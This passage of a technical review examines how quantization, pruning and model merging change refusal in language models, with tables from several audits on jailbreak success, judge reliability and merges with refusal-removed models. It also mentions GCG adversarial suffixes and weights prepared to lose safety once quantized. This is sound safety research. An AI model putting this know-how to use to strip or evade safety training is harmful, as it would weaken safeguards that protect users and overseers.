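| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% / 100% | 90.5% / 99.5% | 31.8% / 62.6% | 25.5% / 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% / 100% | 66.4% / 100% | 53.6% / 77.3% | 55.5% / 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% / 91.8% | 80.0% / 90.5% | 59.5% / 75.5% | 36.4% / 62.3% |
| phi-2 | 58.6% / 70.0% | 55.0% / 72.7% | – | 3.2% / 41.9% |

The judged losses under AWQ and GPTQ are still large, at 16 to 44 points. Part of the difference between the two measures comes from changes in the wording of refusals. Llama-3.2-1B's most common refusal began "I can't assist with" before quantization, "I can't provide instructions" in the AWQ copy and "I can't fulfill that" in the GPTQ copy.

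For the GGUF formats, the losses are much smaller when scored by the judge than by keywords. Three of Kadadekar's ten cases are GGUF copies at 2 or 3 bits, which lost 11 to 14 points by keywords. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives their losses by the judge's scoring as 4 to 8 points. The Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost exactly 10 points by keywords with almost no loss of quality, which appears to meet the stated definition, although Kadadekar did not list it. By the judge's scoring, however, the model refused every request both before and after quantization.

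Qwen2.5-7B labelled the baseline replies of the two Llama models, while Gemma 3 12B labelled the replies of their AWQ and GPTQ copies, so a difference between the judges could look like an effect of quantization. Kadadekar later had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel a sample from all 51 combinations, and all ten cases kept their classification. Inconsistent judging is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

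### Different software for the baseline and the copy

A more serious problem is that Kadadekar ran the baselines and GGUF copies in Ollama but the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers. These programs can differ in how they apply the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. A model learns to refuse within one template and may refuse less reliably in another.

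*Technical Report 136* (Banterhearts, 2026), from the same project, shows how large this effect can be. It compares Ollama with vLLM and TGI, two programs that load the same kind of model files as Transformers. In Ollama, 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B refused 88% to 95% of plain harmful requests and 92.5% to 98.3% of jailbreaks. In vLLM and TGI, the unquantized model refused only 54% and 50%. Lost precision cannot explain the gap, because the unquantized model refused the least. Banterhearts suspects the chat template but has not tested it separately.

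The vLLM and TGI figures combine to about 52% of the 220 requests, compared with 94% for the unquantized model in Ollama. The change of software could therefore account for about 42 of the 62 to 68 points that this model appeared to lose under AWQ and GPTQ. All of these figures are keyword counts, so differences in how the responses were worded may also explain part of the software gap. The gap was smaller for the other two models, about 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 to 7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but those figures are for an overall score that includes bias and truthfulness.

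The quality scores also suggest that something other than the weights changed. Llama-3.2-1B improved by 26 points with AWQ and 27 with GPTQ on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. These scores came from separate tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, which give a model little reason to refuse. That makes the gains hard to explain by Banterhearts' suggestion that a model that has stopped refusing writes longer and more fluent replies. Rounding weights to 4 bits is unlikely to make a model so much better at ordinary tasks, but a different prompt format could well do so.

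Kadadekar made a fairer comparison in August 2026 by running Qwen2.5-1.5B and an AWQ copy of it in the same software, and published the results on a model card that also appears as FriendliAI's *Quantization Details*. The AWQ copy refused all 12 harmful requests that the unquantized model had refused. With so few requests, the true loss could still be as high as 24%, so this result does not contradict the earlier comparison, in which an AWQ copy of the model lost about 18% of its judged refusals.

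Some of the loss is probably real. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, and the judge found that one refused 75.5% of requests and the other 62.3%. The choice of program cannot easily explain this gap, although the two copies were loaded by separate add-on libraries. Measuring the full effect of quantization would require an unquantized copy in Transformers, or at least an 8-bit one, and the audit had neither.

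The Q4_K_M results do not have this problem, because the copies and their baselines all ran in Ollama. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.7 points among the Q4_K_M copies and 2.6 points among the 8-bit copies. Since rounding errors are far smaller at 8-bit than at Q4_K_M, changes of this size are probably normal variation between two versions of a model.

These results make the chat template an important part of any audit. The template may also be a weak point of quantized models. Kaya cites *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), in which Park and colleagues argue that compressing the weights undermines the safety that on-device models get from the chat format.

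### Smaller and mixed changes

Kharinaev and colleagues built a set of safety questions meant to be hard enough to reveal differences between models. They started with the XSafety benchmark and asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to refuse each question on ethical grounds. They kept the questions it rated at least 50% likely to be refused, then removed poorly written ones by hand, which left 1,067. The table shows the share of replies to these questions that a judge model labelled safe.

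| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.25% | 70.10% |

No 4-bit method was safest for both models. QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B's score unchanged but was the worst method for Mistral-7B, while AWQ was the best for Mistral-7B but lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points. It is therefore hard to recommend a method on safety grounds after testing only one model. The results also fit Masud and Shefa's finding that errors of almost the same overall size can strengthen or weaken a learned preference, depending on how they are arranged.

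Five linguists also labelled the replies from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They agreed with one another moderately well, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 92% of replies.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Gibberish or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |
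| Unquantized, with refusal deliberately removed | 58.67% | 37.03% | 2.75% | 1.53% |

These are the best human labels in the four audits, and they support the judge's two main findings for Llama, that safety hardly changed with QUIK at 4 bits and clearly fell with QuIP# at 2 bits. At 2 bits, about half of the drop in safe replies came from gibberish and repetition. The 2-bit copy was much closer to the original than to the last version, which had its refusals removed, so most of its safety training must still have been working.

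Prasad and Pal's audit is the largest by number of replies, with about 322,000. They compared unquantized models with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ copies and used six judge models to label the replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, had the clearest loss of safety, with its attack success rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%. They conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

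They also tested whether quantization and high temperature amplify each other's effects, and found that the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the two. But raising the temperature made vulnerable models' decisions much less consistent, even where the average attack success rate hardly changed. An audit that takes only one reply per request can miss this inconsistency.

Agnihotri and colleagues report results for several abilities. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts in each test. Lower is better in the first two rows and higher in the last two.

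| Test | Unquantized | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| Deceptive replies when prompted to deceive | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| Explicit instructions followed | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| Ordinary user requests answered well | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |

They call this uneven pattern "jagged robustness" and attribute it partly to the subtlety of deceptive requests. Deceptive requests are often morally ambiguous, while most of the unsafe requests are plainly harmful, so a slightly damaged model might fail on the deceptive ones sooner.

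The starting rates explain some of the unevenness, however, because the same disturbance changes a rate near 50% by more points than it changes a low rate. In log-odds, the INT4 copy's increases were 0.44 for deception and 0.31 for unsafe requests, which are much closer together than 11 and 4.3 points. The increase for unsafe requests is also only 13 more fulfilled out of 300. Two independent samples of that size could easily differ by up to 6 points by chance, although testing both copies on the same requests probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

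### Why the audits disagree

Bit width explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. Kharinaev and colleagues found that going from 4 to 2 bits with QuIP# lowered Mistral-7B's safety score by a further 9 points but barely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's. Llama was safer when quantized to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QuIP#. In Banterhearts' judged results, none of the six models lost more than 4 points when quantized to GGUF at roughly 3.5 bits per weight. The project's AWQ and GPTQ copies, at about 4 bits, lost far more, which is another reason to suspect the software.

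The sample text that AWQ and GPTQ use for calibration could plausibly affect refusals, but these audits do little to test this. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B described above was calibrated on 128 samples from Wikipedia articles, which probably contained no refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025), which studies safety risks in quantized models and proposes a repair, compares models quantized with different kinds of data, including ordinary and directly harmful examples.

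But calibration on ordinary text can't cause a collapse by itself. AWQ did little damage to refusal in Kharinaev and colleagues' models, in most of Prasad and Pal's models, and in Qwen3-4B. Kadadekar's audit used default settings throughout, so it can't separate the effect of the calibration text from that of the method.

Small models seem to lose more of their refusals to quantization than large ones. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ reduced keyword refusals by 12 to 19 points in the two 7-billion-weight models and by 21 to 68 points in the four smaller ones. INT4 also damaged Qwen3-1.7B much more than Qwen3-4B. But the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the original safety training's strength, since the unquantized Qwen3-1.7B already fulfilled 57% of unsafe requests.

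The same disturbance also looks larger, in percentage points, when a model's safety training is weak. The increase in SmolLM3-3B's attack success rate is a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds, which would raise a rate of 2% only to about 5%. If most models in an audit have strong safety training, quantization will therefore tend to look harmless, even if rounding errors disturb every model equally.

The choice of prompts has a similar effect. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, AWQ reduced Llama's share of safe replies by 0.6 points on the full XSafety benchmark and by 3.6 points on their harder selection. The unquantized model scored about 93% on both, so the starting rate does not explain the difference. The full benchmark probably contains many questions that a model can answer safely without refusing, and its score on those would not fall if it refused less often.

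Judges become less reliable when quantization damages the text. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a reply from Qwen3-1.7B as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. By this measure, 3% of the unquantized model's replies to unsafe requests were incoherent, compared with 8% for AWQ and 42% for INT4. The INT4 copy's score on a programming test also fell from 41% to 9%. The judge recorded a rise of 21 points in unsafe requests fulfilled, but some of those replies may have been broken text. In one example from the paper, the model answered a request for an insult with a loop of nearly identical sentences about not "insinuating" anyone.

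Broken text can mislead a judge in the other direction too. At 2 bits, Llama-3.2-1B refused 37% of harmful requests according to keyword matching and 98% according to Banterhearts' judge. The judge may have recognised unusual refusals that the keywords missed, or labelled nonsense as refusal because the text contained nothing harmful. The linguists who worked with Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem by putting errors in a separate category.

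The measured rate of fulfilled unsafe requests can differ greatly between judges, even when the replies are coherent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, the unquantized Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests and the INT4 copy 19.0%. In another test from the same paper, with 426 requests and a judge trained for this benchmark, the rates were 35.9% and 44.1%. The rate rose after quantization in both tests, but comparing the baseline from the first with the quantized result from the second would wrongly suggest that it had tripled.

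A change of two or three points from a single run is hard to interpret because a model's decision to refuse or comply can vary randomly between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decision flipped at a rate of 5.1% at a temperature of zero and 23.6% at a temperature of one. These flips can go either way, but they only partly cancel in the average. *Q-resafe* sampled 49 replies per request in one of its tests, each under different settings. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 made Llama-2-7B-chat give an unsafe reply that it had not given before.

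An 8-bit copy is an easy way to estimate this background variation. If refusal changes by several points even at 8 bits, the cause is probably chance or a difference in the set-up. In Qwen3-4B, 8-bit rounding raised the rate of deception by 4.3 points. AWQ's 2.7-point increase is therefore too small to distinguish from background variation, while INT4's 11-point increase is much larger.

### Bias and language

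Models can become more biased without refusing less, so bias and refusal need separate tests. Banterhearts tested bias with BBQ, a set of questions that invite a stereotyped answer, though the correct answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. It scored the answers by automatic matching. GPTQ reduced the share of unstereotyped answers by 18 to 21 percentage points in three models and by 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while AWQ changed it by no more than about 6. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods had almost the same effect on refusal, but GPTQ reduced the share of unstereotyped answers by 18 points and AWQ by only 3.

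The change of software is less of a concern here, because Banterhearts found that bias scores hardly depended on it. Scoring is a bigger problem, because automatic matching counted 64% of the answers from the GPTQ copy of phi-2 as unstereotyped and the judge only 23%. Agnihotri and colleagues avoided judges by comparing the probabilities a model gave each possible answer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the same benchmark rose by about 2 points with INT8 and AWQ and fell by 3 with INT4. With 300 questions, differences this small are little evidence of any change.

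Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, examined bias in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at several precisions. They point out that most studies compare an unquantized model with a single quantized version, which cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden failure below some precision. Many refusal tests have the same limitation.

There is very little evidence about quantized models in languages other than English. Kadadekar used only English prompts, and Kharinaev and colleagues selected their harder questions from the English version of XSafety, which exists in several languages. Models often get far less safety training in other languages, so their refusals there may start out weaker and be easier for quantization to disrupt, but this is a guess.

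### Downloaded copies and larger models

Few audits test the quantized files that people download. Kadadekar's GGUF copies seem to come closest. Kadadekar had to use an 8-bit baseline for the two 7-billion-weight models because Ollama offered no unquantized version, which suggests that the audit used ready-made files. For AWQ and GPTQ, Kadadekar made new copies because people who publish quantized models rarely state which calibration text, group size or random seed they used. A good result for one download labelled "AWQ, 4-bit" is therefore weak evidence about another with the same label. An attacker can also prepare weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them.

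The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion weights or more. Neither Kharinaev and colleagues nor Agnihotri and colleagues tested a quantized model with more than 8 billion weights. Two of the six earlier studies that Kharinaev and colleagues review included models with about 70 billion weights, but both used multiple-choice questions.

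Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Kharinaev and colleagues gave one to the version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, and it scored 73.9%, the same as the original. But linguists labelled 37% of this version's open-ended replies unsafe, compared with 7% of the original's. A model can choose the safe answer on a test and still fulfil a dangerous request, so good multiple-choice results for a large quantized model do not show that it still refuses.

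One study, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, measured refusal in larger models, but it quantized the key-value cache instead of the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for the text a model has already processed. The study tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusal began to fail varied widely between model families, and no single bit width was safe for all of them. Rounding the cache does not change any weights, so it cannot erase a safety update, and the lost refusals must come from disturbance.

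## Refusal tests of pruned and merged models

Pruning and merging can remove more of a safety update than 4-bit quantization usually does, because pruning deletes individual weight changes and merging by averaging shrinks all of them. But some pruned and merged models refuse almost as often as the originals, and in one case light pruning made a model refuse more.

### Light pruning that increased refusal

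Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three chat models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used a popular method called Wanda, which runs sample text through the model and scores each weight:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures how large that input is over the sample. For each output, Wanda sets the share of weights with the lowest scores to zero. A small weight can therefore be kept if its input is usually large.

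To test refusal, the researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,250. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, correct answers and poor or irrelevant answers. The researchers counted every reply except a refusal as a successful attack, so a damaged model could not look safer by writing nonsense.

Llama-2 Chat refused more often as pruning increased to 20%, with an average improvement of 8.5% across the five task categories. At 30%, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. Of the three, only Llama-2 Chat had gone through reinforcement learning for safety.

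These percentages cover only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. These layers hold about a third of Llama-2's weights, so pruning 20% of their weights removes only about 6% of the model. Pruning 20% of the weights in the MLP layers, or in every layer, made the model less resistant to jailbreaks than pruning the attention layers alone.

Hasan and colleagues think that light pruning acts as regularization, removing overly specific details and helping the model apply its training to unusual prompts. They support this with two measurements on Llama-2. Pruning made the words of the harmful task attend more to one another and less to the surrounding jailbreak text, an effect that also peaked at 20% pruning. Jailbreak text also had higher perplexity under the pruned model than under the original, even for tasks that had equal perplexity under both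 models without the jailbreak.

Both measurements fit the explanation, but neither shows that the change in attention caused the extra refusals. With only four levels of pruning to compare, two quantities could easily peak at the same level by chance.

Their other safety tests give weaker support. They put requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, into the same jailbreaks. Llama-2 failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts before pruning, 14 after 20% pruning and 25 after 30%. They also tried GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply. It succeeded on four of ten requests before pruning, none at 30% and four again at 40%. The result at 30% is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.03), but it was one of four comparisons, each with only ten requests.

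The pruned model kept most of its general ability. At 20% pruning, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 48.3% to 47.5% and its mathematics score from 19.7% to 18.2%. However, the refusal tests used only harmful tasks, so they could not show whether pruning had made the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

Pruning might also have damaged the model's ability to write harmful text before it damaged refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately pruned the weights behind harmful replies, models with safety training refused more and models without it refused less. This resembles the contrast between Llama-2 Chat and Mistral, although Wanda does not specifically target those weights.

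### Heavier pruning and broken text

Pruning can also make a model look safer by ruining its writing. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed 10% to 60% of the weights from Llama-2 and Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They compared magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT (which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion) and GBLM (which also uses gradients). They gave the models the beginnings of potentially offensive texts and measured how toxic the continuations were.

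Toxicity fell as pruning increased. In Llama-2-13B, magnitude pruning brought it almost to zero, but by then the model's output was no longer recognisable English. The automatic classifiers classified this text as harmless.

Xu and colleagues contrast their separate measurements with *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong and colleagues, which combines its results into an overall trustworthiness score. An overall score can hide this kind of failure, because text too broken to be offensive improves one part of it. Xu and colleagues also cite that paper for the finding that shrinking a model by 20% can leave perplexity almost unchanged while seriously harming performance on other tasks.

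Measuring toxicity is a poor substitute for measuring refusal. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Tulu-2 instructions and pruned half of its weights, either before or after fine-tuning.

| Version | Conversation (out of 10) | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 5.93 | 0.10% |
| Fine-tuned, then pruned with SparseGPT | 4.12 | 0.07% |
| Fine-tuned, then pruned with Wanda | 3.86 | 0.05% |
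| Fine-tuned, then pruned by magnitude | 2.68 | 0.27% |
| Pruned with SparseGPT, then fine-tuned | 5.18 | 0.05% |
| Pruned with Wanda, then fine-tuned | 5.25 | 0.07% |

Every version produced so little toxic text that the test could hardly detect a loss of safety. The conversation scores are more informative, and they show that fine-tuning after pruning preserved much more ability than fine-tuning before it, because training could adapt the remaining weights. Pruning first might also help refusal, but the experiments did not test this.

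*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates coherent refusals, incoherent replies and coherent harmful replies, which avoids the problem of broken text. It gives the following results for Wanda pruning of LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text.

| Weights pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies | Coherent harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
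| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

The model pruned by 50% gave the fewest harmful replies of the four, so it would look the safest by that measure alone, but it gave two-fifths fewer refusals than it did at 10%. These results show no sign of the improvement that Hasan and colleagues found at 20%. This is consistent with their observation that light pruning helps only models with strong safety training, since LLaVA already fulfilled most harmful requests.

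### Removing whole layers

A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Depth pruning deletes entire blocks. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested depth pruning on four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks, choosing those whose output differed least from their input.

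The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals with a list of phrases, which agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies. They did not check whether the replies without a detected refusal were harmful, and many may have been useless. The same pruning cut the models' mathematics scores to at most 7% of their original level.

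People usually retrain a model briefly after deleting blocks. Dhoka and colleagues retrained pruned models on the unpruned model's replies to several kinds of prompt, including harmful ones, and varied the share of each kind. The mix had a large effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. With equal shares of every kind, the retrained model refused 59% of harmless prompts. Without harmful prompts in the training data, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

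This loss barely shows in the average of the two scores, the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The average is about 73% for the original model and 72% for the model retrained without harmful prompts. By this measure, the retrained model recovered 99% of its original safety, although it refused only about half as many unsafe prompts as the original.

### Why pruning may miss the weights that refusal needs

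Pruning methods that use sample text, such as Wanda, keep the weights that matter most for that text. If the text contains few harmful requests, whether refusal survives depends on how much it relies on the same weights as ordinary writing.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Size of its input on ordinary text | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Score on ordinary text | 0.060 | 0.025 |
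| Size of its input on harmful requests | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Score on harmful requests | 0.060 | 0.200 |

When Wanda scores weights on ordinary text, it deletes weight B, although B matters more when the request is harmful. If B's input were also large on ordinary text, Wanda would keep it. Wei and colleagues found that refusal depends on a small set of weights that are largely separate from those needed for ordinary instructions, so some of them may score low on ordinary text. Light pruning may still do little harm if most of them score high enough to be kept, but the damage would grow as heavier pruning deletes higher-scoring weights.

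Inputs that are large only for particular topics are probably most common in the second half of an MLP layer, where each input comes from a single unit that may respond to very little ordinary text. This could be one reason Llama-2 was easier to jailbreak after MLP pruning than after attention pruning.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs, so it would delete weight A in this example. Removing small weights is also how it erased the refusal training in Yuan and Yuan's bf16-only models.

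Keeping a few important parts may not be enough to protect refusal. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* identifies the attention heads and MLP layers in LLaVA that most affect refusal. Targeting 30 of these parts at 50% pruning left a refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% for random targets. Refusal in this model seems to depend on many parts that can partly replace one another.

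The rule for choosing which weights to remove still affects safety. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changes SparseGPT's rule to also account for social bias. Models from three families were tested on HarmBench, a public set of requests about weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other harms. They gave fewer unsafe replies when pruned with the changed rule than with ordinary SparseGPT at the same share of weights removed, so a rule designed to reduce bias also helped with other kinds of safety.

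### How merging methods combine updates

Plain averaging works because the models in a merge usually come from the same starting model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that two networks trained separately may store the same feature in different positions, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from the same weights keep their features in matching positions. They are also close together, which limits the damage from averaging:

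loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

The loss measures how badly a model performs on a set of examples, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. For two small updates from the same starting model, the last term is small.

This bound does not guarantee that refusal survives. If the examples are harmful requests and only one of the two models learned to refuse them, the average of the two losses is high, so the merged model can answer many harmful requests and still satisfy the bound.

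Other methods try to reduce conflicts between updates:

- Task arithmetic adds each update to the starting model after multiplying it by a chosen coefficient, and the coefficients need not add up to one.
- SLERP follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line.
- TIES drops the smallest changes in each update, chooses the stronger sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign.
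- DARE-TIES applies DARE to each update before resolving the signs.
- Singular-vector merging keeps the strongest patterns of each update and adjusts them so that they interfere less with one another.

TIES gives larger weight changes more influence over the merged model. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merge models trained separately to be helpful, honest and harmless, and try to keep any one model from dominating. In each layer, their version of singular-vector merging sets how much each model's update counts, based on that model's share of the unusually large changes. They report gains of 1% to 3% over earlier merging methods in balancing the three aims.

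### Mixing a chat model with its base model

The simplest test of dilution is to mix a chat model with the base model it was trained from, which has had no safety training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to make chat models less overconfident. They varied the chat model's share of the mix from zero to one and measured safety with ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about different social groups. Higher scores are better in every column of the table. The instruction-following scores are for the same Gemma model.

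| Share of the chat model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, instructions followed | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 26.6 | 58.6 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 58.0 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
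| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

Adding 10% of the base model removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen but hardly affected how well it followed instructions. Qwen lost its whole gain and scored slightly below its base model. If refusal behaves the same way, a small step towards the base model could produce a capable assistant with very little safety training left.

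There is reason to doubt that ToxiGen scores show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the standard ToxiGen task in the evaluation program they used asks the model whether a statement is hateful and marks the answer right or wrong. That would explain why Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 over half of the range, since a model that gave the same answer to almost every question would have a nearly constant score. A model can be bad at labelling hateful statements and still refuse to help build a weapon.

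Dilution also does not easily explain why Qwen's score stays almost flat from 0.3 to 0.9, then jumps by nearly 25 points at the end. Presenting the test questions differently to the official chat models and to the mixes could produce this pattern.

Hu and colleagues argue that such mixes add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, which is at least as unsafe. But the base model is much worse at following instructions, so a 90% mix that had lost its refusals would be far more useful to an attacker.

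### When one update is much larger than the other

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested refusal directly in a merge of two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. They trained one copy on about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks, and the other on about 9,000 examples to grade medical prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 3. They then merged the copies in equal shares.

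They also repeated the experiment with only 9,000 examples for the refusal training. The table shows both versions.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, 262,000 examples | Prompts graded correctly, 262,000 | Jailbreaks refused, 9,000 examples | Prompts graded correctly, 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.4% |
| Trained to grade | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 58.8% | 10.5% |
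| SLERP | 81.2% | 12.9% | 58.8% | 10.5% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 69.2% | 0.4% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

The starting model refused 28.7% of the jailbreaks and graded 0.3% of the prompts correctly. Every merge with the full refusal training therefore kept most of the gain in refusal but lost most of the gain in grading. The plain average still refused 19% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the model trained to refuse and 7% for the starting model.

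In every block, the full refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update. The two updates were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). The difference in size directly affects TIES and DARE-TIES merges because, where two updates change a weight in opposite directions, these methods keep the sign of the larger change. They kept the refusal update's sign in 73.5% of these cases.

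Plain averaging has no such contests and halves both updates, but their sizes can still affect how the merged model answers a harmful prompt. The refusal-trained model declines such a prompt, while the other model grades it, and a single reply can't easily do both. Half of the refusal update is still more than twice as large as the whole grading update, so it probably has more influence over the reply.

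The smaller refusal update was also less robust to plain averaging. It kept 62% of its gain over the starting model, while the full update kept 88%. If halving an update halved its effect on the log-odds of refusing, the averaged models would refuse about 54% of the jailbreaks with the smaller update and 63% with the full one. The model with the smaller update refused 58.8%, fairly close to that estimate, but the one with the full update refused 81.1%, so half of the full update seems to have produced nearly all of its effect.

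Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because grading still failed after the smaller refusal training. Every merged model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four grades, so many of their replies probably contained no valid grade. Grading requires a particular kind of answer as well as a judgement of harm, so it may need to keep more of its update than refusal does. The smaller refusal training also produced a model that was weaker at refusing before merging, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

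Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads, the units within each attention layer, that the grading model needed. With every merging method, the merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of these heads, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly with the full refusal training.

### Adding skills to a safety-tuned model

Most people who merge models want to add a skill to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. If every parent comes from that chat model, they all share its refusal training, so refusal can weaken only if the added updates counteract it.

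Research on this kind of merge first drew attention to the danger of unsafe parent models. Choudhary and colleagues credit *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) with showing that a single misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also cites it as evidence that merging skill models can weaken an aligned model, but the 2026 results show that the effect depends on both the added model and the chat model.

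One study took three chat models and added either a mathematics update or an update from a model whose refusals had been removed. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, it produced 120 merged models. Each was tested on 400 plain HarmBench requests, and a request counted as fulfilled only if two judges agreed that it was. The table shows the attack success rates for task arithmetic.

| Chat model (rate before merging) | Added update | Coefficient 0.2 | Coefficient 0.6 | Coefficient 1.0 |
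|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5%) | Mathematics | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5%) | Refusals removed | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0%) | Mathematics | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0%) | Refusals removed | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B (48.3%) | Mathematics | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B (48.3%) | Refusals removed | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

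For Qwen and Llama, the mathematics update did not reduce refusal at any coefficient. The apparent improvement in refusal came mainly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so the models had not really become safer. The update without refusals did more damage as its coefficient rose.

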